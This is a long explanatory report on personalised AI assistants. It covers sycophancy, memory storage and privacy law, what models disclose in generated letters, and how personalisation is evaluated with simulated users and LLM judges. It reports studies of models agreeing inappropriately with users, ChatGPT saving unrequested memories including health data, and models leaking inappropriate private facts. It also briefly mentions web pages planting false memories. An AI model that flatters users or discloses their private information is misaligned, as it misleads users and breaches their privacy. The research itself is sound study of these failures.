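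A similar statement in the profile may have less effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored how strongly each profile suggested that the person wanted agreement. When the profile was in the prompt, this score had almost no association with inappropriate agreement. Kelley and Riedl, by contrast, found that models were more accommodating in debates when the user's description suggested a wish for validation. Neither study tested an explicit request for candour. Such a test would also need to include valid claims. SycoDrift has none, so a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on it.

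There is more direct evidence that training can reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and others in which fine-tuning on synthetic examples made models less likely to echo a user's opinions. OpenAI's penalty for sycophancy also reduced it in GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 was the only model in the study by Jain and colleagues that neither kind of user history significantly affected. The penalty may not explain GPT-5.1's result, since the models differed in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest rewriting rubrics that treat agreement as kindness and rebalancing preference data to reward correcting users when they are wrong, but these are only proposals.

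The differences between models suggest how much training could reduce inappropriate agreement. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much wider gap than any profile caused. With the matching profile, Claude 4.6 Opus's rate was still only about 0.5%.

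## Privacy, consent and control over stored preferences

Maya told the assistant that she is vegetarian when she asked for a dinner recipe. The company may now hold that fact in a chat log, a profile and the training data for its next model, and the assistant may repeat it in a letter to somebody else. She can reread the chat, but it is harder to see what happens to the fact afterwards.

### From the chat to the profile

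Other people may read the chat itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays contractors to do this. According to an earlier privacy notice for the assistant Gemini (Google, 2025), Google stored human-reviewed chats separately from the user's account for up to three years, even after the user deleted them.

The assistant may then copy the fact into her profile without asking. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European law and donated it to research. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked. The count relied on words such as "remember" and "store", so it may have missed requests worded differently. Most entries (84%) stayed close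 to what the user had said, so unrequested saving was a bigger problem than invented details.

About 7% of the entries held especially sensitive data, and 35% of the 80 participants had health information stored. These percentages are approximate, because a language model classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT wouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked.

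Dash and colleagues also trained models to reword requests before users send them. "Vegetarian dinner recipes" would get Maya the same answer as "I'm vegetarian, so what should I cook?" without stating anything about her. Over 94% of the reworded requests prevented a model from linking the sensitive information to the user. But an assistant that never learns about her diet can't take it into account next time.

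Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, warn that outside content, such as a web page, can also plant false memories. In principle, a system can guard against this by treating such content as untrusted and asking the user before saving anything from it.

### Contextual integrity

Maya's diet isn't a secret, and she would want a friend who is cooking for her to know about it. She would be less pleased to find it in a letter to her landlord. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains the difference. It holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), those norms specify:

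- the type of information
- the person it is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as in confidence

The assistant would give the friend and the landlord the same fact about the same person. Only the recipient and the purpose differ, so a system can't apply the theory by marking each entry in a profile "public" or "private".

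The theory gives less guidance where norms are still forming. Most people know roughly what a doctor may repeat, but few have a settled view of which details an assistant may bring up months later. Studies cited in the same paper found that users like ChatGPT remembering them but don't fully understand what it stores.

### Testing what assistants disclose

Yoon and colleagues used formal letters to test whether models wrote in a suitable style. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used similar tasks to test which facts models disclose. It featured ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each on topics such as health, money, housing and relationships. Each person had about 46 messages to send, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. On average, a message needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 would have been inappropriate to include.

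GPT-5 decided which facts belonged in which message. It judged each case while playing people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The models under test then wrote each message five times with all the facts in the prompt. Two measures summarise the results:

violation rate = facts disclosed at least once where they were inappropriate / facts that were inappropriate for at least one message

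completeness = necessary facts disclosed / all necessary facts, averaged over messages

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5 did not put a quarter of a person's secrets into every letter. The violation rate is cumulative, so one slip in any of more than 200 messages counts against a fact for good. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% only when the model wrote each message five times. This way of counting makes sense for privacy, because a discreet letter tomorrow doesn't undo today's disclosure. If each message had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning Maya's diet, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in n messages would be

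1 − 0.99^n

or 63% for 100 messages.

The models often selected the right subject but included the wrong details. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also 14% of the inappropriate ones. Some errors were much worse, such as a message to a landlord about the terms of a lease that disclosed that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended.

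Instructing GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced its violations but also made it leave out facts that the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before answering worked better, with almost no loss of completeness.

The models date from 2025. Their prompt included an instruction to take the memories into account, which may have encouraged disclosure. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the labels. However, the judge counted a fact as disclosed only if the message stated it in full, so the results leave out hints.

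Training a model to be more helpful can make it more likely to disclose private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that after such training, a model may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application without being asked.

### Facts that the user never stated

An assistant can also reveal something Maya never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one chat and a booking code in another. A directory in a third chat shows that the code stands for a counselling programme. If the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling.

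Yang and colleagues built 288 cases like this and tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which they instructed not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. The model revealed the whole connection in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% of cases when the prompt contained the full conversations. The system with the lowest rate had passed the necessary details to the model in only 60% of trials, so its low rate was largely due to lost information. Filtering each message for sensitive content wouldn't solve the problem, because every message is harmless by itself.

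An answer can reveal a fact without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which an adversary could sometimes infer that a memory was in the prompt from a text that never discussed it. If Maya asks for restaurants for a staff dinner and every suggestion is vegetarian, her colleagues may correctly infer that she is vegetarian. The assistant may also send her dietary preference outside the system before she sees an answer, since OpenAI says ChatGPT can use such preferences to refine a web search.

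### What users can see and change

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users read and correct at least part of what their assistants remember. In November 2026, Google began releasing a memory summary for Gemini, similar to ChatGPT's. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that the summary is officially for adults in the US with a Google AI plan, although it also worked on a free account outside the US. Users can also save their own instructions to Gemini, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

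Claude's memory appears as a list of topics that the user can edit or delete. According to Anthropic, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics by default. If the user allows it to save them, a notice appears each time it does. Claude never saves some details, such as immigration status or financial account numbers, even if the user asks.

All three companies also offer some way to see what shaped an answer. ChatGPT may list the chats, memories, files or emails it used under "Sources", and Claude links to past chats it refers to. Gemini adds a "Your saved info" label. These displays could help Maya work out why she never gets a chicken recipe, but OpenAI warns that Sources may omit some factors, and Google warns that its label sometimes appears by mistake.

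If Maya wants to keep a question out of her profile, she can open a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, she can choose whether a temporary chat uses her existing memories, and the chat won't create new ones unless she saves it.

Moving to a rival assistant has become easier. Google and Anthropic both provide a prompt that asks the old assistant to list what it remembers, and the user pastes the answer into the new one. The result depends on how complete that answer is. Even with a complete list, Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so Maya's diet could be left out.

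Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a second option, uploading the entire chat history. Maya would be giving Google far more than her preferences, and Google uses imported chats to train its models. In April 2026, neither kind of import to Gemini was available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

### Training and advertising

Turning off memory doesn't stop a company from training on chats. ChatGPT has a separate setting for training, "Improve the model for everyone". In Gemini, the training setting is on the user's activity page. Google (2026) says this setting doesn't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Even if the user turns off Keep Activity, human reviewers may still see chats for safety reasons.

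In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to help choose the posts and ads they see, in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics and several other sensitive topics to show ads. Diet isn't on the list, so a chat about lentils could presumably lead to ads for meat substitutes. The exclusion mentions only ads, not posts.

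Meta users can adjust what they see through Ads Preferences, but TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that they can't opt out of having their AI chats used to personalise it. Their WhatsApp chats with the AI won't affect their other Meta accounts unless they link WhatsApp to those accounts. But Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that Meta's revised policy also covers what other people tell its AI about a user. If someone asks what to cook for their vegetarian sister Maya, Meta may record Maya's diet even if she has never used its assistant.

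Meta argues that many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant. That is plausible for a page they have liked. It is harder to defend for a recipe chat under the standard of contextual integrity, because the user shared information to get help with dinner and the company passes it to a system that selects ads.

### Why deletion is easy in text and hard in weights

An entry in a written profile is a line in a database, and the company can find it and remove it. The difficulty is that the same fact may be in several places:

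| What Maya does | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | The chat, file or email that contains the fact |
| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | Mentions in old chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat in ChatGPT | Any saved memory created from it |
| Deletes a chat in Claude | Any memory entries created from it |
| Leaves a temporary chat in ChatGPT unsaved | A copy for up to 30 days |

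Claude's older memory handled this better in one respect, since deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary.

If a company has trained a model on the chat, the fact isn't stored in a line that the company can delete. Training slightly changes many weights, and each change depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and every training example moves it halfway towards a target. Maya's message has a target of 1, so the weight rises to 0.5. The next user's message has a target of 0, so the weight falls to 0.25. If the company now subtracts the 0.5 that Maya's message added, the weight becomes −0.25, but it would have stayed at 0 without her message.

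A company can repeat the training without Maya's message, or it can train the existing model to stop repeating a fact from it. With the second method, it is hard to prove that no trace remains. One remark about Maya's diet probably has little effect on a model that learned from millions of people, but a private adapter trained only on her chats would preserve much more of what she said.

Loomba and Leong stress that talking to an assistant almost never changes the model directly, so Maya can avoid most of the problem by turning off training on her conversations before she mentions anything she might want to erase.

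### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the European Union's main privacy law. Its definition of profiling includes automated processing that evaluates someone's personal preferences, which describes a user profile well. The company needs a legal basis for this, such as consent or a contract, and has to inform the user. Constantin reports that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the duty to inform people lies with the company that collects their data. Maya would also have several rights over her profile:

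- **Access.** She can get a copy of her data, as the participants in Dash and colleagues' study did.
- **Correction.** The company must keep her data accurate. Loomba and Leong point out that a mistaken inference breaches this duty as much as a wrong address does, so "vegetarian" becomes a legal problem as well as a nuisance once she eats fish.
- **Erasure.** She can have her data deleted in many circumstances, though the company may keep what another law obliges it to keep.
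- **Portability.** She can take the data she provided to a rival in a machine-readable form. European regulators' guidance excludes conclusions that the company has drawn from it, so this right may cover her chats but not an inferred preference.
- **Objection.** She can stop the company from using her data for direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose.

Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion and philosophical beliefs, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use it. "Vegetarian" may not count as sensitive data on its own, but "avoids pork and fasts during Ramadan" reveals a religion without naming it. The EU's top court ruled in 2022 that data revealing sensitive information indirectly gets the same protection. An assistant that combines entries from separate chats could therefore create sensitive data from ordinary preferences.

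The newest guidance comes from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), issued on 4 December, says that training models on private communications breaches the GDPR. Several companies had planned to train on messages that their agents could reach, and they have now promised not to. The commission was also concerned that the people at the other end of those messages probably don't know an agent is reading them. The statement deals with training, so it doesn't settle how long an assistant may keep a profile or what it may infer.

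### Keeping the profile on the device

A company can't leak or train on a profile that never leaves the user's phone. The phone-based adapters described earlier keep both the profile and the model on the device. However, the model has to be smaller, which may make its answers worse.

One compromise is to keep the profile on the phone and send only the relevant lines to a large model elsewhere. For a question about insulin, the phone would send "short answers at work" and leave out the user's diet. The company running the model would still receive whatever the phone sends, and choosing the right lines is difficult even for large models.

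Local storage also shifts some of the work to the user. If Maya loses her phone, she loses the profile unless she has a backup, and the assistant on her laptop can't use the preferences stored on her phone unless she synchronises the two. Anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to read the profile. Products don't always offer the choice. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, memory works only when the agent runs in the cloud.

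### More memory or less

The companies present more memory as a benefit to users. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman looking forward to "ai systems that get to know you over your life". Gaertner acknowledges that busy people find it a real relief not to explain themselves every time, but argues that better help also gives the company more to capture. More history can also improve accuracy, as the HorizonBench results suggested.

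The evidence from CIMemories favours collecting less. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added facts inappropriate for the task and kept the number of useful facts constant, GPT-5's violations rose steadily while its completeness stayed the same. The benefit of memory can also be small, as it was for the 87 ChatGPT users who compared answers with and without their memories.

These findings are compatible, because a few entries probably provide most of the benefit. Maya gains a lot from an assistant that knows her diet and how long she wants answers to be at work, but very little from one that remembers every symptom she has looked up. A company could keep the useful entries along with the messages they came from, let the rest expire, and ask before saving anything sensitive. This would also fit the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits companies to the data they need for a stated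 purpose. The assistant would miss some patterns that appear only over years of chats, so Maya might have to tell it that she now eats fish.

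## How to tell whether personalisation works

To keep only the useful entries in a profile, a company has to find out which ones improve the assistant's answers. Researchers usually test this without real users. They write a persona, such as "a nurse who likes short answers", and have a language model play that person in a chat with the assistant. An LLM judge then reads the persona and decides which of two responses suits it better. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference on language technology. Of these, 18 used synthetic users, 17 used LLM judges, and only two included a study with real end users.

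The usual experiment, which tests an assistant on simulated users, is cheap and easy to repeat, but an assistant can do well in it without helping anyone. A simulated Maya starts with a persona that includes the line "wants short answers at work and long ones when she studies", which the real Maya never wrote. If related models play Maya, write the answers and judge them, they may all favour answers that begin "As a busy nurse", which the real Maya might find irritating. Longer or more flattering answers may also score higher for reasons unrelated to her profile.

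The persona also determines which answer counts as correct. Shen and colleagues tested their style adapters on requests from real people in the PRISM dataset, but assigned the preferences themselves. Their results show that the adapters could follow an assigned preference, but don't show whether the people who wrote the requests would have liked the answers.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

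*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer service agent on 165 tasks, first with 451 people playing customers of an airline or a shop, then with 31 simulated users. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

The simulators were easier to serve than people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more lifelike, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The people in this study were also acting, so the gap could be different for customers with real problems.

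Customer service requires little personal taste. Kirk and colleagues ran a more relevant test by giving each returning PRISM participant a simulated twin. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, values and description of how an AI should behave, then ranked the same four models as the person had. Kirk and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (C − D) / 6

Four models form six pairs. C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random rankings average 0.

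| Compared with the person's own ranking | Average τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means that the twin's ranking matched the person's on about 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when Kirk and colleagues combined everyone's rankings, the twins' scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with the scores from real people. A simulator may therefore help a company choose one model for everybody but still be a poor guide to whether Maya's profile improves the answers she gets.

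Part of the problem was the order in which the twins read the conversations. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model in their prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. Averaging rankings over random orders largely cancels this bias, but the bias still distorts each twin's individual ranking.

GPT-4o is an old model, and other simulators may do better. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing. The gap between simulated and real behaviour was large but varied between models, and combining two simulators with complementary behaviour reduced it. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a study with 45 people in a simulated kitchen, simulated users reproduced most of the differences between types of people, such as how much they trusted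 the assistant, but spoke to it much more often than real people did.

Errors in simulating users can also make personalisation look less useful than it is. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Chen in which simulated customers differed less between groups than real customers did. A test with such users could miss a real benefit of treating people differently.

### What LLM judges reward

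*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) started from real people's chats. Models extracted facts about each user, and three annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new request. Five models then wrote responses using those facts. The annotators rated 54.6% of these responses equal to or worse than a generic one.

Every LLM judge rated the personalised responses higher than the annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. However, the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33. The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, so they may have disagreed partly because only the user could have judged the responses.

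Zhang and colleagues also found that models that more often wrote phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning" tended to reward such phrases more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only five models. Switching to a different judge may introduce the opposite bias, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked these phrases down while the annotators hardly cared about them.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could predict what users would dislike. They built a research tool that infers a profile from papers the user chooses, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes the report. The tool did well in tests with synthetic users and LLM judges. Then 21 researchers tried it and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints revealed nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed, such as profiles that applied a claim about some of the user's papers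 to all of them.

Balepur and colleagues then tested four LLM judges on examples of these faults. Each output that users had disliked came with two they had liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better. The task was harder than usual because one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style.

Replacing the judge with real users doesn't remove the bias towards long or flattering answers. For Kirk and colleagues' participants, each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57, so a response 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would be chosen 61% of the time. Among conversations of the same length, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100.

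### Data from real and invented people

PRISM is the main public dataset for studying individual preferences. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then talked to 21 models and gave 68,371 ratings in 8,011 conversations. Each rating is linked to a person, so researchers can test whether a method predicts that person's ratings of other responses.

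PRISM is less useful for studying response length because its models were told to stay under 50 words. It also contains no responses written for a particular user. PRISM-X, the data from Kirk and colleagues' experiment, includes such responses among its 8,473 conversations. Researchers can also use it to study whether preferences last. After two years, 92% of the returning participants agreed that their original description of what they wanted still applied, although 46.8% edited it when given the chance.

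Other datasets cover what PRISM lacks. Community Alignment has about 233,000 comparisons, including many from the same people. The human data released with HorizonBench tracks 52 everyday preferences across seven surveys and includes people's predictions of their own future ratings. Researchers can use it to study preference drift, but it contains no conversations with an assistant.

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a synthetic dataset of 1,000 invented people and more than 20,000 preferences, most of them hidden in ordinary tasks. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that happens to mention their eating habits. Because the researchers know the correct preference, they can test whether a model finds it in a long history, recognises when a preference belongs to somebody else, and obeys a request to forget one.

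Frontier models scored 37% to 48%, while guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice version. A much smaller model trained on the dataset reached 53%, ahead of GPT-5. But GPT-5 generated and checked the data, so the small model may partly have learned how GPT-5 hides preferences in it. The users are also invented, so the scores can't show whether they would have liked the answers.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the successor dataset, starts from more than a million real social media interactions. To protect privacy, the source of this data draws each synthetic user from the pooled histories of about ten people. GPT-5.5 then adds a personality and conversations. The behaviour is more realistic, but the profiles still don't belong to real people who could judge the answers.

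### Trials over days and months

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) gave 40 people an AI diary companion for four months. Each session used one of seven memory systems, chosen at random. All seven included a summary of earlier conversations, and six added past messages. Accuracy on standard memory tests ranged from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with every past message in the prompt. But users' satisfaction hardly differed between systems, and every system's average was within 0.06 standard deviations of the average for the summary alone.

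Every user's companion had a summary, so the result doesn't show that memory is useless. Users also rarely needed more than a summary. Moments that clearly involved memory, such as "As I mentioned before", occurred in only about 3.5% of sessions. In 48 sessions where the user referred to an earlier conversation, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the companion picked up the reference. Even if picking up the reference caused the whole difference, a gain of that size in 3.5% of sessions would raise average satisfaction by only 0.02 standard deviations.

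The companion also often failed to use information it had, a problem that a recall test would not detect. With every past message in its prompt, it answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts behind these references, but mentioned those facts only 7.9% of the time in its ordinary replies.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to three versions of a model that gave relationship advice. One used summaries of earlier conversations, one used a questionnaire the person had filled in, and the control version used neither. After five daily conversations, people could tell when the model was personalised, but they felt no closer to it than the control group did to theirs, and didn't find it more useful or competent. The researchers designed the trial to detect moderate effects, so it could have missed small ones.

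On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the model's advice. The memory group's model had no memories yet, so memory can't explain that group's result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the personalisation instructions, which the control model didn't have, may be responsible.

The trial also found a possible harm. After five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. Memory probably wasn't the cause, since the control group changed too. The questionnaire group showed no such decline. Every group talked to an AI, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

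People may still value being remembered. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress chatbot, 40.7% of people whose version remembered their wearable data praised its tailored responses, compared with 14.3% of the control group. Only people with that version praised its memory or its use of data. Both groups wanted it to remember more of their conversations. Such praise is weak evidence of benefit, because Akbulut and colleagues' participants noticed the personalisation without finding the advice more useful.

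### A convincing test

A better test would follow Maya for several weeks. For a random sample of her own requests, she would see two responses in random order, without knowing how they differ. One would use her profile, and the other would use either no profile or that of a randomly chosen participant. The same model would write every response, with the same personalisation instructions. Each part of this design rules out a different explanation for a good result.

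Maya herself judges the answers she gets, so the result doesn't just reflect a stranger's or a language model's guess about what a nurse would like.

**The test uses new requests.** If it reused the requests that shaped the user's profile, the assistant could win by repeating answers the user had already approved. Random sampling also includes requests where the assistant should ignore the profile. PrefEval omits such requests, while the tests for over-personalisation concentrate on them.

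**The test needs some responses that use another person's profile.** If a stranger's profile improves Maya's answers as much as her own does, the benefit comes from the extra text or from changes that most people like. The test also needs responses with no profile, because her profile could do better than a stranger's only because the stranger's leads to chicken recipes. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) applied a similar idea to the text of conversations with 80 people, testing whether replies were specific to the participant or only to the subject.

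**Experts score accuracy and safety separately.** Maya can't mark an answer down for omitting a warning she doesn't know it needs. The experts shouldn't know which version they are reading or how she rated it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial in which clinicians rated medical safety and participants rated their own satisfaction. Participants preferred the specialised agents to a basic chatbot, and clinicians rated both similarly high for safety.

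**Maya gives her opinion again later.** A second rating after a week can catch advice that sounded good but didn't work, and ratings over several weeks can show whether she only liked the novelty. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the questionnaire group became less reluctant to follow advice over the five days, so a one-day study would have made the questionnaire look worse. Some harms also take time to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that followed 1,400 adults for three weeks and included a group with no AI, which Akbulut and colleagues' trial lacked.

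Making both responses equally long would remove a bias, but it would also remove the benefit Maya wants most at work. The researchers should therefore report the result with and without an adjustment for length.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose that Maya really prefers the personalised response 55% of the time. To distinguish this from 50%, a test needs approximately

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

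Here p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.55. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is (0.98 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780 independent comparisons.

At one comparison a day, Maya would need more than two years, and her diet would probably change before she finished. She would need 194 comparisons if the true rate were 60% and 47 if it were 70%, so a test of one person can show only a large benefit in a reasonable time.

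Researchers therefore pool comparisons from many users, but those from the same person aren't independent. Suppose half of users prefer personalised responses 70% of the time and the other half only 40%, which averages 55%. A test that happened to recruit too many from the first half would overstate the benefit, however many comparisons each person made. The usual correction multiplies the required number by

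1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of comparisons per user and ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's results are. In this example, ρ is about 0.09. With 20 comparisons each, the multiplier is 2.71, so the test needs about 2,100 comparisons from 106 users. Treating them all as independent would suggest that 39 users were enough. Extra comparisons from the same people help less and less, and even an unlimited number from each would leave the test needing about 70 users.

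Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who made 15 comparisons each. If all 420 comparisons had been independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 67% win rate would have been about 62% to 72%. The published interval was about twice as wide, possibly because comparisons by the same volunteer were correlated.

A pooled test can show that personalisation helps users on average without showing which users it helps. In the example, a user who prefers the personalised response only 40% of the time would have about a one in four chance of choosing it in at least half of 20 comparisons. The company couldn't reliably tell from those comparisons whether personalisation was making that user's answers worse.
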